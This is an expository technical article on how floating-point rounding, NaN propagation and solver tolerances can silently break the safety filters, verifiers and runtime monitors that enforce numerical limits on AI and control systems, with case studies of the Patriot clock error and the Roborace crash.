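# Software correctness of the numerical tools that enforce AI safety constraints

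## What a numerical safety guarantee depends on

A numerical safety guarantee is a mathematical statement that an AI system will stay within some limit, together with a program that enforces or checks that limit. The limit may be that a robot's hand does not touch an obstacle, or that an image classifier gives the same label to every image close to a given one. The mathematics nearly always involves real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits. The program can represent only finitely many numbers, so it rounds most results to the nearest one. This rounding is usually harmless, but occasionally it makes a broken limit appear to hold, and the program continues without an error message.

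### From theorem to deployed program

A program can correct a robot's commands to keep its hand clear of a cup. The safety guarantee begins as a theorem about equations that describe how the arm moves. The theorem guarantees that the hand never reaches the cup if the equations fit the real arm, the sensors supply the arm's true position, and the command satisfies a certain inequality at every instant.

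An algorithm then has to find such a command. The proof that it succeeds usually assumes exact arithmetic, and many algorithms only approach the answer, stopping when the remaining error falls below a tolerance. A programmer then implements the algorithm in code that uses a particular number format. The guarantee now also requires that rounding never makes a comparison give the wrong result, that no intermediate result is too large for the format, and that the code uses the same formulas as the proof.

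The program that runs also differs somewhat from the source code. A compiler has translated it, perhaps reordering a sum for speed, and libraries maintained by others do much of the arithmetic. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) groups all of this under the deployment environment, which includes the number format, the hardware, the software optimisations, the order of operations and any randomness in them. It treats a deployed neural network as a different mathematical object from the network in the proof. Even the weights may differ, since the number format may not be able to represent the theoretical values exactly.

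### Certificates, filters and monitors

The tools that hold AI systems to such limits act at different times. Some produce an offline certificate before the system goes into use. A neural network verifier, for example, takes a trained network and a property and tries to prove that the property holds for every input in some region, which contains far too many inputs to test one by one. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a yearly contest among these verifiers. A typical task gives the tool a classifier of handwritten digits, one image and a radius. The tool must prove that no change to the image within the radius alters the label, or produce an image within the radius that gets a different label. The contest awards 10 points for a right answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one.

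The organisers found that rounding made even the judging difficult. In earlier years they accepted a counterexample that met the constraints to within a small tolerance. But a property that is true as written can become false when its constraints are loosened, so two tools with opposite answers could in principle both count as right. In 2026 the organisers checked each counterexample's input against the specification with no tolerance and ran the network on it in one fixed software environment. If the resulting output missed its constraint by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool still got full points, but its counterexample could not be used to refute another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. It makes the verdicts reproducible, but whether a borderline counterexample is valid still depends on the implementation.

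A safety filter runs alongside the system and changes each proposed command as little as possible. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds one to a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The filter, AEGIS, encloses the robot's hand and the most threatening obstacle in ellipsoids and solves a small optimisation problem at every step to keep them apart. On a simulated benchmark of 1,600 episodes, the robot avoided all collisions in 77.9% of episodes when it could only shift its hand and 68.9% when it could also rotate it, compared with 18.7% and 17.1% without the filter. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) lists AEGIS alongside a filter by Brunke and colleagues that enforces semantic constraints on the same kind of model.

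AEGIS comes with a theorem that the hand will not collide with the obstacle if the ellipsoids enclose both. One step of the proof assumes that the solver strictly enforces the constraint. Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions to misread images and to parts of the arm that the filter does not cover, rather than to the control logic. They support this with a plot in which the safety measure stays positive as the robot nears an obstacle, but a positive value does not establish that the solver satisfied its inequality at every step.

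A runtime monitor passes commands through unchanged until some condition fails, then triggers a fallback. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes an aviation example, the automatic ground collision avoidance system, which tracks the terrain and the aircraft's path. When it predicts a crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. Engineers have also used this kind of monitor to supervise a neural network that taxis an aircraft. This approach is attractive because nobody needs to prove the network safe, provided the monitor and the fallback manoeuvre are.

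Switching of this sort takes the controls away all at once. Singletary and colleagues built a system called Guardrails that instead blends the pilot's command with a backup manoeuvre, giving the backup more weight as the aircraft nears a limit. In September 2024 they tested it on a modified F-16 with a human pilot, who at times deliberately tried to break the limits, and they report success in all 14 tests. One test limited the load on the pilot to between 0.2 and 4 g. In the simplified model of the aircraft, the load follows the command without overshooting, so clamping the command is enough to keep the load within the limits. In flight, the command stayed within the limits but the measured load went outside them by fractions of a g. This happened because the model didn't exactly match the aircraft, so more accurate arithmetic would not have prevented it.

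### Control barrier functions

The theorem behind AEGIS and many other filters uses a control barrier function. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, give the standard definition. Let x be the state of the system, such as its positions and velocities, and u the command. The state changes at the rate

$$\dot{x} = f(x) + g(x)u,$$

where f describes how the system moves by itself and g how a command alters the motion. A function h marks out the safe set: h(x) is positive inside it, zero on its edge and negative outside. By the chain rule, h changes at the rate L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u, where L_f h is the gradient of h multiplied by f, and L_g h is the gradient multiplied by g. The function h is a control barrier function if at every state some allowed command satisfies

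$$L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u \ge -\alpha(h(x)),$$

where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. Given a proposed command u_nom, the filter then solves

$$\min_u \tfrac{1}{2}\|u - u_{\text{nom}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u \ge -\alpha(h(x)).$$

This is a quadratic program, an optimisation problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. It is quick to solve because the constraint is linear in u once the state is known. AEGIS takes about a third of a millisecond per step.

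The inequality keeps the state in the safe set by limiting how fast h can fall, with a stricter limit nearer the edge. Deep inside the set, h can fall quickly. On the edge, h is zero, so the right-hand side is zero and h cannot fall. For the common choice α(h) = γh, with γ a positive constant, the inequality makes the derivative of e^{γt}h(t) nonnegative. Hence h(t) ≥ h(0)e^{−γt}, so if h starts positive, it stays positive.

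For example, a hand is moving straight at a wall, h is its distance from the wall in metres, and u is its velocity away from the wall. With α(h) = 10h, which Hu and colleagues use, the constraint becomes u ≥ −10h. At a distance of 5 cm the hand may approach at no more than 0.5 m/s, so the filter reduces a proposed 0.8 m/s to 0.5 m/s. At 1 cm the limit is 0.1 m/s. The limit shrinks to zero with the distance, so the hand never reaches the wall.

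The guarantee requires the inequality to hold at every instant, but a computer issues commands at intervals. Suppose the filter computes the velocity −10h and the robot holds it for T seconds. The new distance to the wall is h(1 − 10T). At 20 commands a second, the distance halves with each step and stays positive. At fewer than 10 commands a second, it becomes negative, which means the hand goes through the wall even though each command satisfied the inequality when the filter computed it.

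Ames and colleagues also require that the function h be continuously differentiable, that its gradient not vanish on the edge of the safe set, and that the filtered command vary continuously with the state. They prove that if noise or a modelling error pushes the state out of the safe set, a controller that satisfies the inequality drives it back. A small numerical error in one command therefore need not be disastrous, provided that the errors stay small and the program keeps computing sensible commands.

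Real motors also have limits, so near a boundary there may be no permissible command that satisfies the inequality. Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha (2026), in *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, treat this case for a single safety constraint. They write the constraint as a·u ≥ b, where a collects the entries of L_g h(x) and b stands for −L_f h(x) − α(h(x)). The value of a·u is largest when each motor is set to whichever of its limits increases it most, and if that value is below b, the problem has no solution. Otherwise, their algorithm finds the exact optimum for n motors after at most 2n changes of slope along a piecewise linear path. Unlike general-purpose solvers, the algorithm has no tolerance to choose, but its result is exact only in real arithmetic, and running it on a computer still introduces rounding error.

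### Floating-point arithmetic

Most numerical programs use floating-point numbers, which consist of a sign, a string of binary digits called the significand, and an exponent that sets the power of two by which the significand is multiplied. Such a format can represent one half and seven eighths exactly, but not one tenth, because its binary expansion never ends. The 32-bit format instead stores one tenth as 13421773 × 2⁻²⁷, or about 0.1000000015 (Hartmanns, 2021, *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic*).

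The unit roundoff of a format is the largest relative error that rounding a number to the nearest available value can cause, as long as the number lies within the format's normal range. It depends on the length of the significand, while the exponent sets the range. Neural networks often run in shorter formats, which save memory and time.

| Format | Stored significand bits | Exponent bits | Unit roundoff | Largest finite number |
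|---|---|---|---|---|
| float64 (double precision) | 52 | 11 | 2⁻⁵³ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | ≈ 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ |
| float32 (single precision) | 23 | 8 | 2⁻²⁴ ≈ 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | ≈ 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| float16 | 10 | 5 | 2⁻¹¹ ≈ 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 65,504 |
| bfloat16 | 7 | 8 | 2⁻⁸ ≈ 3.9 × 10⁻³ | ≈ 3.4 × 10³⁸ |

The two 16-bit formats fail in different ways. The product 300 × 300 is too large for float16 and overflows to infinity; subtracting infinity from infinity then gives NaN ("not a number"). In bfloat16 the product fits, but is rounded from 90,000 to 90,112. Such rounding matters when a monitor compares a score with a threshold. Between 0.5 and 1, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.004 apart, so a score of 0.899 and a threshold of 0.9 both become 0.8984375. A monitor that raises an alarm at or above the threshold will therefore raise one for a score of 0.899, while a monitor that requires a score strictly above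 the threshold will not raise one for either 0.899 or 0.9.

Rounding also makes the order of operations matter. In float64, the numbers just above 2⁵³ are two apart, so 2⁵³ + 1 falls halfway between two available values. The default rule rounds ties to the neighbour whose last binary digit is zero, which here is 2⁵³. So 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, computed from left to right, gives 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives the correct answer, 1. Floating-point addition is therefore not associative, unlike addition of real numbers. A neural network layer consists mostly of long sums, and parallel hardware may add the terms in an order that varies between machines or even between runs.

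For a sum of n products, the rounding error can reach roughly n times the unit roundoff times the sum of the absolute values of the terms. If large terms cancel, the true result may be far smaller than this bound, and the computed result may even have the wrong sign. Safety constraints are prone to this problem because a·u − b is close to zero near the limit, and the filter uses only its sign. Autenrieb and colleagues point out that a computed value of zero or more does not imply that the true value is zero or more. In 1,920 feasible test problems, the largest shortfall they recorded for their main algorithm was 5.63 × 10⁻¹².

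An error of that size would have no noticeable effect on a robot, and a designer can allow for it by requiring a slightly larger margin. The same error is more serious when a program uses the sign of a computed value to reach a yes-or-no conclusion, as a verifier does when it reports that a property holds.

### Interval arithmetic

One remedy is interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound. It rounds the lower bound down and the upper bound up, so the exact result always lies between them. In the sum above, 2⁵³ + 1 becomes the interval from 2⁵³ to 2⁵³ + 2. Subtracting 2⁵³ leaves the interval from 0 to 2, which contains the right answer, 1. The interval's width shows how much uncertainty the rounding introduced.

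The bounds from interval arithmetic can be very loose. If x lies between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic puts x − x between −1 and 1, because it treats the two occurrences of x as unrelated. Neural network verifiers keep the bounds tighter by carrying formulas along with them. The bounds also may not cover what another program computes. Interval arithmetic returns exactly 1 for 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1, but a program that adds the same terms in the order 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gets 0 in double precision. Szász and colleagues therefore distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the exact value, from practical soundness, which concerns the deployed program's output.

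Autenrieb and colleagues propose using interval arithmetic to check the output of their filter. An ordinary floating-point routine suggests a command, and a separate routine uses outward rounding to compute lower bounds for a·u − b and for the distance of each motor from its limits. It accepts the command only if no bound is negative. If the command fails, the program can try the command that sets each motor to whichever limit makes a·u largest. It can also prove that no command is acceptable by showing that even the largest attainable a·u is less than b. If neither proof succeeds, the program must report the case as unresolved, which an ordinary comparison never does.

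This design takes the optimiser out of the trusted base, the set of parts that must be correct for the proof to hold. A bug in the optimiser can reduce performance but cannot get an unsafe command past the check. The interval routine and everything that produces a and b remain in the trusted base. Autenrieb and colleagues state that errors in the model, the state estimate and the motors' response need separate analysis, as does the motion between samples. They used ordinary residual checks in their experiments, so the results do not test the gate.

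### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

The standard example of a fatal rounding error predates all of these filters. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile struck a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 Americans. A Patriot battery, a radar and missile unit deployed to shoot down such missiles, did not fire. The official account is *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates government programmes for the US Congress.

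After the radar picked up a possible missile, the battery's computer predicted where the object would appear next and looked only within that area, called the range gate. An object found there counted as a confirmed Scud. The prediction needed the time in seconds, but the computer's clock counted tenths of a second since the last restart, so the program multiplied the count by 0.1. In binary, 0.1 has infinitely many digits, and the computer's 24-bit registers cut it off at 0.00011001100110011001100 (Saǧlam, 2016, *Deadly Round-Off Error*). The stored value was 0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰), which made the calculated time too small by about 9.5 × 10⁻⁸ seconds for every tick of the clock.

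The battery had been running for over 100 hours. In 100 hours the clock ticks 3,600,000 times, so an error of 9.5 × 10⁻⁸ seconds per tick adds up to about 0.34 seconds. GAO gives the error as 0.3433 seconds and the resulting shift in the range gate as 687 metres. That shift implies a faster missile than the 3,750 miles an hour GAO states elsewhere in its report, which would give about 575 metres. The Army estimated that the system would lose its target once the shift reached half the range gate, after about 20 hours.

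Storing 0.1 inexactly explains only part of the failure. *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, a short article by Skeel from July 1992, observes that tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses. If both times are too small by the same proportion, subtracting one from the other removes nearly all of the error. Skeel found that programmers had added a more accurate routine for converting the clock time, to cope with fast ballistic missiles, but had not put it in all of the roughly half a dozen places that needed it. The computer was therefore subtracting an inaccurate time from an accurate one, so the errors no longer cancelled and the whole 0.34 seconds remained.

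How the Army used the battery mattered as much. Its designers had expected it to stay only a few hours in one place. On 11 February the Army's Patriot Project Office received Israeli data showing a 20 percent shift after eight hours. Officials assumed that other users did not run their batteries that long, but they corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. Five days later they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Restarting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock to zero.

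A correct clock might not have saved the barracks, since, as Skeel notes, there were serious doubts that Patriots could hit Scuds at all. But it would have let the battery track the missile and fire. Instead, according to Saǧlam, the computer classified the Scud as a false detection, and the operators saw no sign of it on their screens, although a unit further forward had tracked it and they were expecting it. The corrected software reached Dhahran the next day.

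## An invalid number that steered a race car into a wall

The Patriot's clock reading was slightly too small. Floating-point arithmetic can also produce a value that is not a number, and in October 2020 such a value locked the steering of a self-driving race car.

Roborace was a racing series in which teams ran their own driving software on identical electric cars. On 29 October, at the Thruxton circuit in Britain, each car was to drive three timed laps. The car run by Acronis SIT Autonomous, a team of four engineers from the Schaffhausen Institute of Technology in Switzerland, veered right as it accelerated from the line. According to CarAdvice's *Roborace autonomous car slams into pit-wall before reaching first corner*, the car hit the pit wall within seconds and lost its front splitter.

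The Next Web's *Watch this self-driving race car hilariously smash into a wall* (2020) reported that the team principal could not immediately explain the crash. The only detailed account is a Reddit post by someone who claimed to be one of the team's engineers. AudiMan2011 reproduces the post and its later updates in *RoboRace*, a thread on the GTPlanet forum.

During the initialisation lap, when a human driver takes the car from the pits to the start line, the steering signal became NaN and the steering locked at its right-hand limit. When the autonomous run started, the acceleration command worked normally but the steering did not respond. According to the logs, the planned path was sensible and the controller was commanding left. The engineer suspected a short spike in the controller's inputs, which the software would normally have filtered out. The team had not seen this in days of testing,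 and none of the updates explains where the NaN came from.

The post also doesn't explain how the controller could be commanding left while the steering signal was NaN. A smoothing filter between the two could explain this, though the engineer mentions none. If each output were 0.9 times the previous output plus 0.1 times the new command, a single NaN would make every later output NaN, however sensible the new commands were. A momentary fault on the initialisation lap could then last into the race.

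If a component failed or stopped producing output, the car's software would apply the emergency brakes and warn the operators. But the NaN counted as output, and the engineer wrote that the team had designed all its checks for numbers only. The command then travelled over the car's internal data link, a controller area network (CAN), which had no code for NaN and turned it into a very large ordinary number. The engineer did not describe the conversion, but reading the bits of a NaN as an integer would have this effect. The usual 32-bit NaN becomes 2,143,289,344 when read this way.

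The NaN appeared on the telemetry screens among about 1,500 other values. *Here’s Why That Autonomous Race Car Crashed Straight Into a Wall* (Stumpf, 2020) quotes the engineer's explanation that operators usually watched only the status flags, which were all green. The team made fixes overnight and sent the car away for repair. It drove the second round in a default Roborace car, as Engadget's *Roborace engineer explains why a driverless racecar drove into a wall* (2020) reported, and finished second.

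### Why a limit check can miss NaN

Nearly all numerical software relies on IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic, under which invalid operations such as 0/0 and √−1 return NaN. Further arithmetic on a NaN nearly always gives NaN again, but comparisons can only return true or false. Testing whether NaN is less than, greater than, or equal to any number returns false, as does testing whether NaN equals itself.

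The way a programmer writes a limit check therefore matters. If the steering angle x must stay within 0.4 radians, these two lines of C++ do the same thing for every ordinary number:

```
if (std::abs(x) > 0.4) stop();
if (!(std::abs(x) <= 0.4)) stop();
```

The first line stops the car if x exceeds the limit. That test is false when x is NaN, so the car keeps going. The second line stops the car unless x is within the limit, which is also false for NaN, so the car stops. A runtime monitor that triggers its fallback when h(x) < 0 has the same weakness as the first line. Autenrieb and colleagues propose an interval check that accepts a command only if no bound is negative. For the same reason, that check should test that every bound is at least zero, rather than test whether any bound is below zero.

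An explicit test such as `std::isfinite(x)` is clearer and also rejects infinity, although some compiler flags allow the compiler to delete such tests.

A program can also pick up a NaN and then lose it. *FlowFPX* (Allred, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a loop that searches a list for its largest value and replaces the current maximum whenever the next value is not less than or equal to it. For the list 1, 5, NaN, 4, the NaN replaces the 5 and the 4 then replaces the NaN, because any "≤" comparison with NaN is false. The loop returns 4, although the largest number in the list is 5. A monitor that keeps only the worst reading so far could lose an invalid reading in the same way, so it should stop at the first NaN or record it separately.

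### Clamps and the rules for minimum and maximum

When a command is out of range, many controllers clamp it instead of stopping. They replace any value below a lower limit `lo` with `lo` and any value above an upper limit `hi` with `hi`. A common way to write this in C++ is `std::max(lo, std::min(x, hi))`.

`std::min(a, b)` returns b if b < a and otherwise a, while `std::max(a, b)` returns b if a < b and otherwise a. Any comparison with NaN is false, so both functions return their first argument when either argument is NaN. If x is NaN, `std::max(lo, std::min(x, hi))` therefore returns lo, because the inner call returns NaN and the outer call then returns its first argument. If the inner call is written `std::min(hi, x)` instead, the result is hi.

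| Clamp | Result when x is NaN |
|---|---|
| `std::max(lo, std::min(x, hi))` | lo |
| `std::max(lo, std::min(hi, x))` | hi |
| `std::max(std::min(x, hi), lo)` | NaN |

If lo and hi are the steering limits, the first clamp turns NaN into full lock in one direction, and the second turns it into full lock in the other. Such a clamp may not have caused this crash. The team wrote its controller in MATLAB, and the engineer attributed the large number to the data link. Whether a clamp or the data link converts the NaN, the result is an ordinary number, so a later check for NaN will not detect the error.

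The floating-point standard itself used to have awkward rules for minimum and maximum. The 2008 version defined maxNum, which returned the ordinary number if the other operand was a quiet NaN, the usual kind. If the other operand was a signalling NaN, a rarer kind that raises an exception when a program uses it, maxNum returned a quiet NaN. The result could therefore depend on how a program grouped the operands. With a signalling NaN s,

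$$\text{maxNum}(\text{maxNum}(1, s), 2) = \text{maxNum}(\text{NaN}, 2) = 2,$$

$$\text{maxNum}(1, \text{maxNum}(s, 2)) = \text{maxNum}(1, \text{NaN}) = 1.$$

The 2019 version replaced these operations with two families. Minimum and maximum return NaN if either operand is NaN, while minimumNumber and maximumNumber return the ordinary number if there is one. In both families, the result no longer depends on how the operands are grouped. Demmel, Dongarra and colleagues call the change a bug fix in *Proposed Consistent Exception Handling for the BLAS and LAPACK* (2022), but warn that programming languages and compilers will take a while to adopt it. Pereira showed in *Exception handling for the BLAS and LAPACK* (2022) that the Fortran compiler gfortran 12.2 returned NaN for the minimum of NaN and 1, but 1 for the minimum of 1 and NaN.

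The new rules make the result predictable, but they do not make a clamp safe. A clamp built from minimum and maximum passes the NaN on, so a later check can at least find it. One built from minimumNumber and maximumNumber returns one of the steering limits.

### Linear algebra libraries that lose a NaN

Demmel and colleagues cite the Roborace crash and the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket as reasons to examine two libraries that much numerical software depends on. The BLAS (Basic Linear Algebra Subprograms) perform operations such as multiplying matrices. LAPACK uses them to solve systems of equations and compute eigenvalues. Each has a freely available reference version, and chip makers supply faster ones.

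Under the proposed rule, a NaN or infinity that is in the input or arises during the calculation should reach the output unless there is a mathematical reason for it not to. The reference BLAS broke this rule in several places. The routine ISAMAX, which finds the position of the entry with the largest absolute value, returned position 3 for the list 0, NaN, 2 but position 1 for NaN, 0, 2. Other routines skipped multiplications by zero to save time, although zero times NaN is NaN under IEEE 754.

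Together these shortcuts can remove a NaN completely. Demmel and colleagues give the system

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ \text{NaN} & 2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}x_1\\ x_2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0\\ 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

LAPACK's SGESV routine solves the linear system by Gaussian elimination. It first calls ISAMAX to choose the largest entry in the first column, and ISAMAX picks the 1 because "NaN > 1" is false. The next step should subtract NaN × 0 from the 2, which would give NaN, but the older version of the routine skips the multiplication and leaves the 2 unchanged. It skips NaN × 0 again when it solves for the unknowns. It returns x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0.5, with no sign that the matrix contained an invalid entry.

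This answer is defensible if NaN stands for an unknown finite number, since zero times any finite number is zero, but it is wrong if the unknown value could be infinite. The library did not follow either interpretation consistently. In another example, Demmel and colleagues used its triangular solver on a system of equations with NaNs in the matrix. The solver returned ordinary numbers when the matrix was stored directly and NaN when the same matrix was stored in transposed form.

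Checking the input for NaN does not always prevent NaN from appearing later. LAPACKE, the C interface to LAPACK, can check matrices for NaN but not for infinity. Some routines rescale the matrix according to its largest entry. If that entry is infinite, the scaling factor is zero, which turns the finite entries into 0 and the infinite ones into NaN after the check has passed.

Not every NaN is a fault. The eigenvalue routine SSTEMR allows NaNs in its inner loop and checks for them only every 128 steps, because checking at each step would be slow. It handles them internally and still returns the right answer, so a rule that stopped the program at the first NaN would break the routine.

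### What the libraries have adopted

Demmel and colleagues proposed changing ISAMAX to return the position of the first NaN, and removing the shortcuts that skip zeros inside vectors and matrices. They also designed new versions of the LAPACK routines, with names ending in _EC for "error checking". The caller can check nothing, only the traditional conditions, the inputs and outputs for NaN and infinity, or the internal calls as well. The existing routines would behave as before, so old programs would not need changes. This was their ninth design, after users had asked for everything from detailed reports to no checks.

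Under the proposal, either NaN or infinity counts as a warning, because the order of operations can determine which one appears. If x + x overflows, the sum of x, x, −x and −x can be ∞, −∞, NaN or the correct answer, 0.

LAPACK has adopted parts of this. Version 3.10.1 added tests that run when a user builds the library and check how the compiler handles complex arithmetic, minimum and maximum. Pereira then tested eight library versions on their routines for locating the largest entry. Only a beta of LAPACK 3.11 followed the proposed rule for both real and complex numbers. Intel's MKL and another library, BLIS, followed it for real numbers only, and the versions from Apple, IBM and OpenBLAS failed both tests, as did two older versions of LAPACK. Two months later, a user reported in Red Hat Bugzilla's *lapack-3.11.0 is available* (2022) that the finished version 3.11 appeared to handle NaN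 and infinity worse than before in some cases.

Later releases have fixed individual routines. OpenBLAS 0.3.25 adopted a LAPACK 3.12 fix for NaN handling in a routine that estimates condition numbers. In April 2026, OpenBLAS 0.3.33 adopted input checks for NaN in an eigenvalue routine from the forthcoming LAPACK 3.13.0. LAPACK (2025) does not list the _EC interface among the changes in version 3.12.1.

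*Interface for Sparse Linear Algebra Operations* (2024) adapts the propagation rule to sparse matrices, which store only some of their entries. The omitted zeros take no part in the arithmetic, so a NaN elsewhere does not reach the result through them.

Four years after the original proposal, Demmel, Henry and colleagues write in *How to grade the accuracy of the BLAS* (2026) that even the reference BLAS can handle exceptions inconsistently. They propose a pass-or-fail grade for exception handling, but have yet to write the tests. They also point out that methods like Strassen's, which multiply matrices faster by using fewer multiplications, can change where a NaN ends up. With the ordinary method, a NaN in one row of the first matrix affects only that row of the product, but these faster methods can spread it to other rows. A program that checks only the entries it expects to be affected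 may therefore miss some.

### Finite-value checks and fallbacks

A fail-safe design checks that each value is finite and within range wherever it passes from one component to another. The check has to come before any clamp or conversion that could turn a NaN into an ordinary number. In the Roborace car, it would have had to come before the command entered the data link. The link's message format could also reserve a code for "invalid", which the steering unit would treat as a signal to brake.

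The program also needs a defined response when a check fails. If a filter has already stored the bad value, the program must reset the filter as well as discard the value. The right fallback depends on the system. A race car alone on a track can brake, but holding its last steering angle could take it off the track at the next bend. An aircraft cannot simply stop, so it needs a different fallback. If the fallback calculates its command from the same inputs, it may receive the same NaN.

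Finite-value checks cannot detect a number that is finite but wrong. If the suspected spike had reached the steering as a large angle instead of NaN, only a limit on the angle or its rate of change could have caught it.

The check may also be switched off or contain a bug of its own. According to Intel's documentation, its version of LAPACKE checks matrices for NaN by default, but users can disable the check with an environment variable, and the middle-level interface does not have it. In *Fix 32-bit integer overflow in LAPACKE nancheck index arithmetic*, the programmer changangela (June 2026) reported a bug in OpenBLAS's copy of the check. Some of its routines calculated array positions with 32-bit integers, which cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. In a square matrix with 46,341 or more rows, the position could exceed that limit. In tests with 47,000 rows, the check crashed for some storage formats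 and missed a NaN for others. OpenBLAS merged the correction the same day, but the reference LAPACK, from which it had copied the code, had the same bug.

### Tools that trace NaN

When a NaN appears, the operation that created it may have run thousands of steps earlier. Allred and colleagues built FloatTracker, a tool for the programming language Julia, to find that operation. The programmer replaces ordinary numbers with a special type that records three kinds of event: an operation creates a NaN or infinity, passes one on, or receives one and returns an ordinary value. Allred and colleagues call the third kind a "kill", and comparisons are a common cause.

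They tried the tool on a simulation of shallow water after setting its time step too large. The log showed that one NaN came from subtracting −∞ from −∞, and that an infinity came from squaring −1.515 × 10³¹. The true square, about 2.3 × 10⁶², is far beyond the largest float32 number. The log of newly created values alone ran to more than 10,000 lines, so the tool also draws a graph of the parts of the program that produce the most of them.

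FloatTracker can also insert NaNs to test how a program responds, a form of fuzzing that Demmel and colleagues had proposed for LAPACK. In a widely used solver for differential equations, an inserted NaN caused the program to print a message that it would exit and then loop forever. The inner loop did the work only while the current time, multiplied by another variable, was less than the next stopping time. Because that variable had become NaN, the condition was always false, and the outer loop never ran out of stopping times. Allred and colleagues considered this case harmless because the program was already supposed to stop. In a controller, the same loop would cut off the commands, a failure that the Roborace team's emergency braking did cover.

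Tools like FloatTracker find only the NaNs that occur in the runs a programmer tries, and FloatTracker cannot follow calculations on graphics processors. A companion program, GPU-FPX, detects exceptions there. In one fluid simulation, it found three NaNs, one infinity and two divisions by zero.

*NaN-Propagation* (2025) uses NaN to trace which outputs of a program depend on which inputs when the source code is not available. The method sets one input to NaN and records which outputs become NaN. If the program halts with an error, the user knows the test has failed and can switch to another method. It is more serious if the program replaces NaN with an ordinary number without raising an error, because the method then misses a real dependence. The paper describes such overwriting as quite rare in engineering analysis code, but a clamp written as `std::max(lo, std::min(x, hi))` causes it.

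## Solver tolerances in a safety filter

A command can be finite and within the motors' limits but still violate the safety constraint. Most safety filters compute their commands with an iterative solver, which returns a success status once the remaining error falls below its tolerance, so an accepted command can violate the constraint by almost the whole tolerance. With some default settings, this error can exceed 0.001.

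### When a solver stops

OSQP is an open-source solver for quadratic programs. A safety filter gives it a matrix A, with one row for each safety constraint and each motor limit. The solver looks for the command u nearest the proposed one that keeps every entry of Au between given bounds. As OSQP's *The solver* explains, the algorithm also keeps a second vector z, whose entries always lie within the bounds, and the difference between Au and z shrinks towards zero if the problem has a solution. It stops when

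$$\|Au - z\|_\infty \le \varepsilon_{\text{abs}} + \varepsilon_{\text{rel}}\max\{\|Au\|_\infty, \|z\|_\infty\}$$

and a similar test indicates that the command is close to optimal. Here ‖·‖∞ means the largest absolute value in the vector. Since z satisfies every constraint, Au can miss a constraint by at most the right-hand side. OSQP's *Solver settings* gives a default of 0.001 for both ε_abs and ε_rel.

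The relative part of the tolerance depends on the largest entry in the whole problem. Suppose one row limits a torque to 50 newton-metres and another limits the speed of a robot's hand in metres per second. When the torque is at its limit, the tolerance for both rows is 0.001 + 0.001 × 50 = 0.051, so the speed can be wrong by up to 5.1 centimetres per second. If the programmer had written the speed row in centimetres per second, the same tolerance would allow an error of only 0.051 centimetres per second. OSQP rescales the problem internally, but by default it applies the stopping test in the user's units.

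Greenstone (2017) reported a violation of this kind in *adherence to constraints*, a post on OSQP's user forum. OSQP returned the status "solved", but variables that had to be at least zero were as low as −0.00056. With tolerances ten times smaller, the lowest value was worse, at −0.0043. If the defaults were the same then as now, the stopping rule permits the first value in any problem, but the second only if some entry was larger than about 42. Bartolomeo Stellato, one of OSQP's developers, recommended a new release with minor bug fixes, so a bug may also have contributed.

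The tolerance can change when one program calls another. CVXR, a modelling package for R, calls OSQP with both tolerances at 10⁻⁵, according to CVXR's *Dealing with Solver-Specific Parameters*. An engineer who tests a filter in CVXR and then calls OSQP directly on the robot with OSQP's default settings makes the tolerances 100 times larger. The solver qpax stops when the largest error in the conditions for an optimum, which include the constraints, is below a set tolerance. qpax's *Solver settings* gives a default of 10⁻⁵. The Python library cbfpy, which builds safety filters on qpax, raises that default to 10⁻³, according to cbfpy's *CBF Config*.

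Other software sets stricter tolerances. MathWorks' *Constraint Enforcement* describes a ready-made filter, built for the simulation program Simulink, that engineers also use to restrict reinforcement learning agents. The filter's default tolerance for constraint violations is 10⁻⁶. PREDICT-EPFL, a research group in Lausanne, sets its solver PIQP to tolerances of 10⁻⁸ absolute and 10⁻⁹ relative, but warns that these values suit 64-bit arithmetic and that the solver may not converge in 32-bit arithmetic. Near 50, neighbouring float32 numbers are about 4 × 10⁻⁶ apart, so a program using them cannot measure an error as small as 10⁻⁸.

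### How far the state can leave the safe set

Suppose the solver meets the barrier constraint only up to an error e. With α(h) = γh, the safety function h then obeys

$$\dot h \ge -\gamma h - e.$$

Let k = h + e/γ. Its rate of change is at least −γk, so the argument that kept h positive under the exact constraint now keeps k positive. Written out for h, this gives

$$h(t) \ge -\frac{e}{\gamma} + \left(h(0) + \frac{e}{\gamma}\right)\exp(-\gamma t).$$

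If a system starts in the safe set, h can therefore fall towards −e/γ, but no lower. *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (2018) proves more generally that a bounded disturbance acting on the system enlarges the set in which the controller keeps the state, and that this enlargement shrinks to zero as the disturbance does.

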